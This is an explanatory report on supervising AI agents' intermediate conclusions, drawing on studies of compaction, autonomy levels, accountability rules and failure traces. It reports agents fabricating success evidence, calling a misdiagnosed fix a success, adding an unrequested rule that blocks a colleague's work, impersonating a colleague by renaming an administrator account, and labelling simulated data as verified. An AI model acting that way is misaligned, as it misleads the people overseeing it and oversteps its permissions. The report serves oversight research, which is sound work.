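# How people supervise the conclusions AI agents draw from their own intermediate results

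## How an agent turns raw results into findings

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again, until it stops. The tools are ordinary software, such as a command line, a web browser or a database. A second program, the harness, supplies the text that the model reads, runs the tools and keeps the files and notes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) count the model and the harness together as the agent. This makes sense because the harness largely determines which earlier results are still in the text the model reads when it draws a conclusion.

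Agents now spend hours debugging software, running experiments and analysing data, and most of the results they produce need interpreting. A test may fail because the code is wrong or because the test is, and a new method may score higher than an old one because it is better or by chance. The agent decides between these explanations as it works, usually without asking anyone, and plans its next steps accordingly. An intermediate finding is a statement the agent makes during the task about what a result means and then uses in later steps. The supervisor is the person who sets the task, may intervene, and accepts or rejects the finished work. That person has to judge a final report that rests on many intermediate findings.

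### The loop of a long task

Wang and colleagues call a task "long-horizon" when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier work across repeated interactions. No fixed number of steps makes a task long-horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the typical case of debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

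1. The agent reads the instruction and any saved notes, and plans a next step.
2. It acts: the model writes a command or a piece of code, and the harness runs it.
3. The tool returns a result, such as a number, an error message, a table or a plot.
4. The agent interprets the result, deciding what it means for the task.
5. The agent, or the harness on its behalf, writes a note or a summary.
6. The agent plans again, now with the note in front of it, and the cycle repeats.
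7. When the agent judges the task complete, it writes a final report and stops.

Wang and colleagues combine interpreting and recording in one phase, "observe and integrate", and make verification a separate phase. Separating verification is useful because nothing in the loop forces an agent to verify, so it can plan its next ten steps on an interpretation it has never tested.

One of the simpler working versions is the Ralph loop, a short script that Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson popularised. According to the engineering blog post *Long-running Agents*, the script picks the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and the saved notes, calls the agent and runs tests. It then adds what happened to a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and starts over. The plan and notes are stored in files, outside the model's working text. Scientific work follows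 the same loop on a larger scale. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard, describes a process that goes from literature review through hypothesis, experiment design, coding and analysis to drafting, with a path from the analysis back to a new hypothesis.

An agent's run produces a trace, which records the messages, tool calls, tool results and, if the harness shows it, the model's written reasoning. The run also produces artifacts such as code, data, logs, plots and drafts.

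### An example: why did accuracy fall?

Suppose a company has a model that sorts customers' messages by subject. The model sorted 91% of the messages in a test file correctly on Monday and 84% on Thursday. A supervisor asks an agent to find out why and fix the problem.

The agent begins by repeating Thursday's measurement. The evaluation script prints an accuracy of 84% and a count of 5,200 messages scored. The agent then reads the week's change log and finds that a colleague deleted duplicate messages from the training data on Tuesday, and that the company then retrained the model. The timing fits, so the agent writes "Cause of accuracy drop: removal of duplicates from training data" in its notes file without testing this explanation.

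The agent takes three further steps based on that line. It restores Monday's copy of the data folder, then retrains and re-evaluates the model, which reaches 91% accuracy. Finally, it adds a rule to the company's software that blocks anyone from removing duplicates. It reports that removing duplicates caused the problem and restoring the data fixed it, and it cites the 91% accuracy as proof.

The numbers in the report are all correct, but the explanation is wrong. On Wednesday someone had added 1,200 harder messages to the test file, which is in the same folder as the training data. The model sorted 3,640 of 4,000 messages correctly on Monday and 4,368 of 5,200 on Thursday. It did as well on the old messages as before but got only 728 of the new ones right, about 61%, which accounts for the whole fall in the score. When the agent restored the folder, it also brought back the shorter, easier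 test file, and the score rose for that reason alone. This kind of run is called a false success, because the agent reports it as successful although the task was not done. The output of the first command included the figure of 5,200 messages, which would have exposed the mistake, but the agent left it out of the notes.

### Result, reading, note and synthesis

The example contains four things that are easy to run together, because in a finished report they all appear as plain statements of fact.

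| | In the example | Where a person finds it | What produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw result | Accuracy 84%, messages scored 5,200 | Tool output in the trace, or a log file | The evaluation script |
| Reading | The removal of duplicates lowered accuracy | Written reasoning in the trace, where the harness shows it | The model |
| Note | "Cause of accuracy drop: removal of duplicates from training data" | Notes file, progress file or summary | The model, or a separate summarising model |
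| Synthesis | Cause, repair and proof, joined in one account | Final report | The model, working mostly from notes |

The clearest distinction is between the raw result and everything else. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026), a study of how agents condense their own history, describes a run as a sequence of actions and outputs in which only the outputs come from the environment. The agent produces the actions and any reasoning around them. In the example, the script would have printed 84% and 5,200 whatever the agent believed about duplicates, though a raw result can still mislead, for instance when the script has a bug.

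A reading is a hypothesis about a result, and several readings usually fit. The fall to 84% could have come from damaged training data, a changed test file, a bug in the script or an unlucky retraining run. An agent may well treat its preferred reading as a guess while reasoning, but it tends to state that guess as fact in its note. "The timing fits, so this is probably the cause" becomes "Cause:", which omits both the doubt and the grounds for the claim. The note then lacks provenance, a recorded link from the claim back to the data, code or source it came from. If the agent had written "inferred from the change log, not tested", a later step could have tested the claim.

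An agent can combine true findings into a false account. Accuracy did return to 91% after the agent restored the folder, but when this is presented alongside the note about duplicates, it appears to confirm the note. The report's claim that the fault is repaired is the agent's assessment of its own work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, observes in an engineering post on long-running agents that agents tend to rate their own work too favorably.

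### Why later steps read the note

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every command and result uses up part of it. Models also make poorer use of distant information as the text grows longer, so a large window helps less than its size suggests. Harnesses therefore shorten the history during the run. The usual method is compaction, in which a model summarizes the run so far and the summary replaces the original text. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long tasks, with agent systems triggering it well before the window is full.

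The mechanics are simple. In the version that *RECAP* (2026) sets out, the harness keeps the task instruction and the last few steps word for word and replaces everything between them with the summary. Min and Chen write the agent's working text after compaction number t as

P + M(t) + R(t)

where P is the fixed instruction, M(t) the summary and R(t) the latest exchange with the tools. The summarising model produces M(t) from P, R(t), the previous summary M(t−1) and H(t), the stretch of history since that summary. So H(t) reaches the agent only through M(t), and each summary is raw material for the next. In the accuracy example, a compaction just after the agent wrote its note would probably keep the line about duplicates, which looks important, and lose the count of messages, which looks incidental. From then on the agent would be working from its own explanation.

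Compacting an agent's history into a summary removes 90 to 99% of the text, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and the model's choice of what to keep can differ from one run to the next. Min and Chen measured the effect on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps on behalf of simulated users. An agent that kept its full history solved 84.1% of the tasks on average, while the same agent working from ordinary summaries solved 76.8%. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the acting agent fixed and changed only the model that writes the summaries, and found that success on coding tasks was sensitive to the quality of the summaries.

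Summaries also mix results with the summarising model's own reasoning. Min and Chen collected 29 of the summary prompts from widely used agent systems, and found that 21 require decisions or next steps. The prompt in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, includes "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". To write this, the model has to reason about where the task stands. In one of Min and Chen's cases, a user wants to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turns this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sends every title it has found, including ones the friend never asked for. After compaction, the agent cannot tell which entries came from the environment and which the summarising model added. In the summaries Min and Chen examined, about two thirds of the open to-do items had no source in any output. Developers have noticed the problem, and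 Hermes, another agent system, now puts a notice above each summary telling the agent to treat it as background and not as instructions.

When a task outlasts a single session, the harness can also clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with a written handoff, a document that gives the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic relied on such resets with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as it approached what it took to be its context limit. With Opus 4.5, the company went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction. The blog slhck.info (2026) favors handoffs over what it calls "invisible compaction". A handoff is also useful to a supervisor because it is a file that anyone can open. However, a fresh agent depends on its predecessor's account at least as much as an agent with a compacted context depends on its summary.

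The raw results often remain available after an agent has written up its findings. Recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, try to keep large command outputs in scratch files outside the conversation and search them when needed. But an agent has to decide to check those files, and it has little reason to if it already has a note headed "Cause".

### Where a person can look

Each step of the loop leaves something to inspect. A supervisor can read the plan before the agent acts, the tool output in the trace, the reasoning that follows it, the notes file, the handoff between sessions, and the final report with its artifacts. The Kempner Institute's handbook marks three of these steps for review: forming a hypothesis, writing and running code, and drafting the write-up.

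In the accuracy example, a check at any of the three points could have caught the error, but a later check would have left more work to undo. When the agent formed its hypothesis, a supervisor could have asked what evidence besides the timing pointed to the duplicates, and the correction would have taken one line in a notes file. Before the agent restored the folder, the supervisor could have looked at its contents and found the test file. At the draft stage, the supervisor could have used two log files to check whether the 84% and the 91% came from the same test, but by then there would have been a retrained model to discard and a rule blocking a harmless clean-up to remove. A supervisor who read only the report might miss the error, because the cause, repair and recovered score it describes are consistent with one another.

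OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. It reports that, over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### The size of agent tasks at the end of 2026

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than the human would. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now complete tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These are mostly tidy tasks with checkable answers. *The Most Important Charts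 in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with records of real work and found that, at 80% success, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Even so, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that the company's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

Agents' work has grown in volume as well as difficulty. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours of agent activity, for every eight-hour day a person worked, and more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. Nobody can read all the output, and even single traces can be too long. Wang and colleagues, who read traces from start to finish for their study, dropped seven that ran past 200,000 characters because "nobody, human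 or model, reads those in one pass". A trace of that length is some 33,000 words and takes more than two hours to read at an ordinary pace. They also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business whose runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is about 400 times as long, at four characters to a token.

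## Who decides and who answers for the conclusions

In the accuracy example, the agent concluded that removing duplicates had lowered the score, so it changed the company's software. The supervisor never considered whether that conclusion was right, but will have to explain the change if it causes trouble. People use the word "responsible" for three things in a case like this. Interpreting is working out what a result means. Accepting is treating an interpretation as settled, with the authority to let later work build on it. Answering is having to explain a conclusion, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

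An agent can interpret results and, if nothing stops it, accept its own interpretations. Being accountable for a conclusion also requires someone to answer to. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, follow the public administration scholar Mark Bovens in tying accountability to a forum, a body that can question an actor, judge the answers and require a correction. A log may serve as evidence before such a forum, but keeping one does not make anybody answerable. An agent will produce an explanation when asked, but no employer, journal or court can discipline it.

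Answering for a model's conclusions can involve withdrawing or revising them after release. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

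The table sets out how interpreting, accepting and answering can fall for five decisions that come up in most long tasks.

| Decision | Interpreting | Accepting | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Supervisor, if the task names one; otherwise the agent | Supervisor, if the measure is in a plan they approve; agent, if it picks or changes the measure during the run | Supervisor |
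| Excluding data | Usually the agent, while cleaning the data | Supervisor, if exclusions need sign-off; agent, if its script simply drops the records | Supervisor, even for records they did not know were missing |
| Naming a cause | Usually the agent, from logs and tests | Supervisor, if the agent must show its evidence before starting a repair; agent, if it notes the cause and carries on | Supervisor, along with anyone who releases the repair |
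| Declaring a check passed | Agent, or a script with a fixed threshold | Supervisor, if they read the output; agent, if it moves straight to the next step | Supervisor |
| Stating the final claim | Agent drafts; supervisor may rewrite | Supervisor, by signing, merging or submitting; agent, if it can publish or deploy directly | Supervisor, or the named authors of a paper |

A person is always accountable for an agent's conclusions, but who accepts them depends on how someone set up the run. Acceptance often happens by default, because the agent writes a conclusion in a note and continues. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked the engineer with authority over the deployment whether to deploy the fix. Claude had already accepted the diagnosis and decided that the test had passed. An engineer who approved the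 deployment without reviewing those two decisions would be accountable for them as well as for the deployment.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have used scales for decades to describe how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts current scales for AI agents into those that grade the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The last kind is the most useful to a supervisor because it describes what the person still has to judge.

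Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) present the best-known scale of this kind in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user, and they treat it as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. To illustrate this, they describe how the work would go at each of five levels when the same agent is asked for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

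| User's role | What the agent does | What the user judges |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request, completes lines of code | Which sources and data to use, what they mean and what to do next |
| Collaborator | Reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | The plan, the split of the work, and the findings in a shared document that the user can edit |
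| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking for guidance on the way | The plan, the reliability of the references and the directions worth pursuing |
| Approver | Chooses the datasets and analyses them | Whether to supply passwords or access keys, and whether the proposed report format is suitable |
| Observer | Everything, including the final report | Whether to use the emergency off-switch |

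Supervision of intermediate findings changes most between the consultant and approver roles. A consultant sees the references and can question the agent's direction while the work is under way. An approver signs off on access and on actions that the agent classes as consequential, but the agent picks the data and decides what they show. In the accuracy example, an agent at this level might have asked permission to overwrite the data folder, and a supervisor who agreed would have approved the command without considering the diagnosis behind it. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. Interpretations are even harder to classify, because a line in a notes file changes nothing outside the run when the agent writes it.

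They also suggest finding the right level by experiment. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person adds approvals in the next round, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The level is the least human involvement the agent needs to reach it. The method needs tasks that someone can score, so it suits debugging with known faults better than open research, where nobody has the answer in advance.

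Other schemes grade authority directly. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) sets five levels, AL0 to AL4, according to who may carry out a task, break it into parts, start it and change the terms of the collaboration. An agent can hold different levels in different tasks. The levels don't cover who decides what a result means, so a team using the scheme would have to assign that authority separately.

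### What people now delegate

OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research is the most detailed account of delegation inside a company. It estimates that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, double the share in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The type of task mattered even more than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates for August to mid-October of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

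Watching a training run for problems requires interpreting results, so the 79% figure is evidence against any general claim that agents cannot interpret results. Based on the same figures, a supervisor has good reason not to apply the same acceptance rule to every task. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so some of the rise since March could reflect better choices by people.

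Choosing what to investigate remains more of a human job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, drawing on OpenAI's earlier figures, describes high-level planning by agents as rare. In the November report, the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

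Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee it. The company reports its own figures on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The labels resemble those of the software engineering scheme but mean different things. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. It did none of the work fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its records, Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because the 26% depends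 partly on an AI system's interpretation of records about AI systems, it is best treated as approximate.

Outside the AI companies, delegation started at a lower level but is spreading. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submit at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT, mostly for reading and writing. When developing a specific research question, the scientists usually supplied it themselves. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise. They may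 have checked some of the other answers elsewhere, which would not appear in the messages.

### Rules that make people answerable

Scientific publishing settled early who answers for a paper produced with AI. In January 2023, arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before journals publish them, issued a policy that authors may use AI tools but may not list them as authors. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. The journal *Nature* adopted the same rule on authorship that month, because authorship carries accountability for the work and a program cannot take it on. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also excludes chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The physicist Matthew Schwartz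 accepted this responsibility in writing for a paper produced with Claude.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override what it produces. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

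These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the resulting regulation delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change what the oversight duty requires. The duties will apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products such as machinery from August 2028, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) also expects the Act to take full effect that year. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought itself time. Even then, most agents that debug software or analyse research data will probably not count as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific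 research.

Neither the authorship rules nor the Act specifies how much checking is enough. The medical editors tell authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and be wrong, but they do not say whether that means rereading the text or rerunning the analysis. An author who has read only the abstract signs the same statement as one who has traced every number to its source. Shi and DiFranzo list what a public account of a check should contain: who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens if the check fails. A supervisor can comply with the authorship rules without being able to provide any of this information.

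### Whether the supervisor can still judge

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build agents leaves people with an oversight role they cannot perform. To approve a step properly, a person has to assess it with expert knowledge of the task, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee side effects, usually while trying to get their own work done with the agent. Requests keep arriving, the supporting material is long and scattered, and people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue.

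Mitchell and colleagues add that supervising in this way weakens people's ability to supervise. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of automated plants lose practice as machines take over, and so are least prepared when the machines fail. By the same reasoning, a researcher who has stopped analysing data by hand will be slower to notice an implausible result. If developers treat users' approvals as evidence of success in training, careless approvals could also damage the models by rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim.

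Shi and DiFranzo reach a similar conclusion. They describe a "reduced-supervision paradox", in which an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends on the permissions, records and checks in the harness around the agent. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, including 46 research papers, and recorded which of these controls each one clearly described. Traces or other monitoring were clearly described in 37. Only 6 clearly placed a checkpoint before a consequential action, though another 40 described checkpoints in part, and only 4 described a checker that was clearly independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did most of the classification. The counts cover only what the public documents describe, so the systems may have other controls.

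Their case is most persuasive about the source of the supervisor's evidence. One agent may do the work, write the explanation, check the result and state its confidence. A person who reads only that agent's account can judge whether it is coherent, as it was in the accuracy example. They can still reject the report, but the account gives them no independent reason to do so.

The claim about declining skill has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own descriptions of losing concentration and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with language models, which they call initial evidence. Neither measures how well someone supervises a debugging or research task over months. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions.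 That is a good reply when an agent edits files or sends messages, but it is less convincing for a written finding, which a supervisor can evaluate much like any other document if the evidence comes with it.

The case for delegating a whole task and reviewing it at the end starts with people's limited attention. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers have an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. If each of four agents asked for approval every five minutes, the researcher would face a decision every 75 seconds and could do little else. Single steps also give a reviewer little to go on. Restoring Monday's data folder was a reasonable command on its own, and the mistake shows up only when someone compares the two test runs, which is easier once both are complete. Feng and colleagues also point out that users who intervene may introduce errors when the material is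 too complex for them to follow. In software, a team can often undo a bad change before it reaches anyone.

The critics accept much of this. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval leads to habitual, superficial consent, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. The remaining dispute is whether a review at the end comes in time and rests on enough evidence. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a coding agent whose work a person reviews before merging it into the shared code. The review can stop the merge, but it comes too late if a test has already contacted an outside service or a command has exposed a password. An intermediate finding can also do damage during the run, as the note about duplicates did.

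A reviewer also cannot tell from an average success rate, however high, whether a particular report comes from a task that succeeded. Of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, 46% succeeded without a person's help. Reviewing everything at the end, like approving every step, takes more attention than people have. According to IT之家, automated monitoring at Anthropic flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further examination and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people, or about one in every 2,000 flagged.

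## How a wrong interpretation enters a task and spreads

A wrong interpretation usually does its damage some time after the agent makes it. The agent stores it in a note or plan and reuses it in later steps. Most such errors eventually produce a symptom, a visible sign that something is wrong. In the accuracy example, the error originated in the guess about duplicates, and the agent reused its note twice, to restore the folder and to write the new rule. No symptom appeared, because the score had recovered.

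Wang and colleagues describe an agent's run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and the run ended with nothing copied. The error began when the agent decided to rename the account. After that, the agent believed it had asked Alex, and it relied on that belief in every turn of waiting, although two of the outputs it received contained evidence against it.

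### Four kinds of origin

The way to check a false line in a notes file depends on where the correct information was, even though such lines look much the same however they got there. Wang and colleagues used a short decision tree to sort 95 failed runs by the origin of the failure. Four of the categories matter most to someone checking an agent's findings.

| Origin | What happens | Example | Where the correct information was | Runs |
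|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated result | The agent asserts a fact, result or check that it never obtained | It gives a tool a placeholder in place of an access key, and the tool reports success | Outside the run, because the agent never looked | 25 |
| Misread observation | The agent receives an output and misreads it or leaves it out | It drops the count of 5,200 messages from its notes | In the tool output | 10 |
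| Poor decision | The agent has adequate information and still chooses wrongly | It renames its own account instead of searching the staff directory | In the text the agent was working from | 40 |
| Defective brief | The instructions are wrong and the agent could not have known | The task names the wrong test file | With the person who wrote the task | 4 |

Faulty handoffs between agents, faulty tool interfaces and one fault in the environment account for the other 16 runs. In ten runs, a managing agent handed its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the user's question.

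A reviewer who checks a note against the trace will catch a misread observation, because the original output is there to compare. The reviewer will catch a fabrication only if they notice that no output supports the claim. If the brief itself is wrong, no check that uses it as the standard will reveal the error.

### The study of 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues examined where errors enter a run, how far they spread and whether anything in the trace contradicts them. They used two public collections of traces from systems in which several agents divide the work. The larger, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts to answer questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. Some come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrating agent directs specialists such as a web surfer and a coder, and the rest from CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts. They completed 96 records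 within their budget and excluded one because its final answer was correct. Of the remaining 95, 88 came from Who&When.

The annotation protocol is about four pages long and has 38 fields. For each run, the annotator read the whole trace and identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. It recorded the kind of fault, which later steps reused the faulty information, and where the failure became visible. It also recorded any earlier evidence against the error, what the agents did with that evidence, and whether any response removed the fault. Each step named in a record had to point to a specific place in the trace. A pilot on 20 traces revealed 14 points where the protocol's vocabulary did not fit, and the group revised the protocol before continuing.

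Errors in the Who&When runs tended to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error's origin and its symptom was 67% of the run. Agents retained and reused the faulty information in 74 of the 95 runs, commonly by forming a belief, passing it to another agent and then acting on it. Misread observations took the longest to surface, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for fabrications, but there were only ten misread observations.

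In 68 runs, or 72%, the trace contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was available by the time the agent made the error. Agents used the evidence in 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 others, or 88% of the 68, an agent had the evidence but did not use it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For instance, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

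Noticing a problem did not lead to a proper repair either. An agent, a tool or a checker flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the faulty information, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same loop in a different form. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping.

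Because every run in the sample failed, the 88% is not an estimate of how often agents in general ignore contradicting evidence. An agent that read the evidence and corrected itself would often have succeeded, and its run would then have been left out of the sample. For the same reason, the sample would contain few complete repairs even if agents often made them. The 72% is more useful to a supervisor because it means that in most of these failures, a person reading the trace could in principle have found the contradiction without running anything new.

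The annotation is the weakest part of the study. Claude, a language model, produced every record, using a separate instance for each trace, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators. Their best outside check uses existing human labels for the Who&When runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the assumption that the labelled step acted on, and later in 11. Agreement within one step was 66% for the short CaptainAgent runs but 45% for the longer Magentic-One runs, which are closer to the tasks people now delegate. The group expects a human check to change some of the error-type labels, so the counts in the table are less certain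 than the finding that errors enter early.

The traces come from older public collections of question-answering and programming tasks in closed test environments, and none involves a human supervisor. About 16 of the 29 Magentic-One runs failed with a final answer that no agent had written, which the harness printed after the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator.

### Early errors and late symptoms in coding

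*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that Wang and colleagues cite, supports the early timing. It examined coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers combined seven models with three harnesses and kept the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 combinations. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently reviewed each failed run before settling them.

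The annotators marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; lock-in, after which the agent never recovered; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Within individual runs, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, shorter than these medians suggest, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The annotators judged lock-in in hindsight because they saw no later recovery, but recovery may still have been possible.

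In one run, the agent looked for a repository at step 2 and tried to move into its folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output to mean that it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, 17 steps before a supervisor watching for error messages would have seen anything wrong.

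About 58% of the decisive errors came from misusing information that was available to the agent, and 33% from a lack of knowledge or skill. The largest single cause, at 31%, was a false premise, where the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. In one case the system printed "sudo: not found", which means that a program for running commands as an administrator is missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and set up the required folder in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues count this as a false premise, but under the other study's decision tree it would probably be a misread observation. Such differences may explain why misread outputs account for 4% of errors in one study and 11% in the other.

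The studies also differ on when fabrication occurs. Among the coding agents, 26% of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success, but 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in, when the run had already gone wrong. Wang and colleagues found that fabrication started 26% of the failures they studied, ranging from 7% for Magentic-One to 39% for CaptainAgent. Fabrication can therefore cause a failure or follow from one, so a supervisor who finds it late in a trace should still look for an earlier error.

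In 24% of the failed runs, the agent misdiagnosed the problem and spent most of its time after lock-in repairing the wrong thing. These runs accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents wasted after lock-in. The models date from 2025 and passed 19% to 45% of the tasks, depending on the combination of model and harness. Current agents would fail fewer tasks, and the timing of their remaining failures may differ.

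Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. In about 43% of the failed runs, they found no decisive first mistake, and the failure built up over several weak decisions. When there was a decisive first mistake, it was most often an error of reasoning or planning. Rejected commands and repeated actions were more common than these errors overall, but they mostly resulted from earlier problems. Some of the runs come from the same published collection that Zhao and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

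### When an agent combines its findings

In software work, a failed test or rejected command often exposes an error eventually. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, largely because of such feedback. In the biological analyses, agents tended to miss the mistake and leave it uncorrected. The group calls these comparisons directional because the samples are small, with only 102 runs from biology. The difference is plausible, since a mistaken interpretation of a dataset rarely produces an error message.

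An evaluation of Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, gives separate accuracy figures for analysing data and for interpreting the results. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. It runs many agents in parallel, some analysing data and others searching the literature. After each cycle, it adds summaries of their outputs to a shared store, which it uses to choose the next tasks. At the end, it combines the findings into reports.

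To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They repeated data analyses and searched published work for support for literature claims. For interpretations, they judged whether the inference was reasonable given the findings it was based on.

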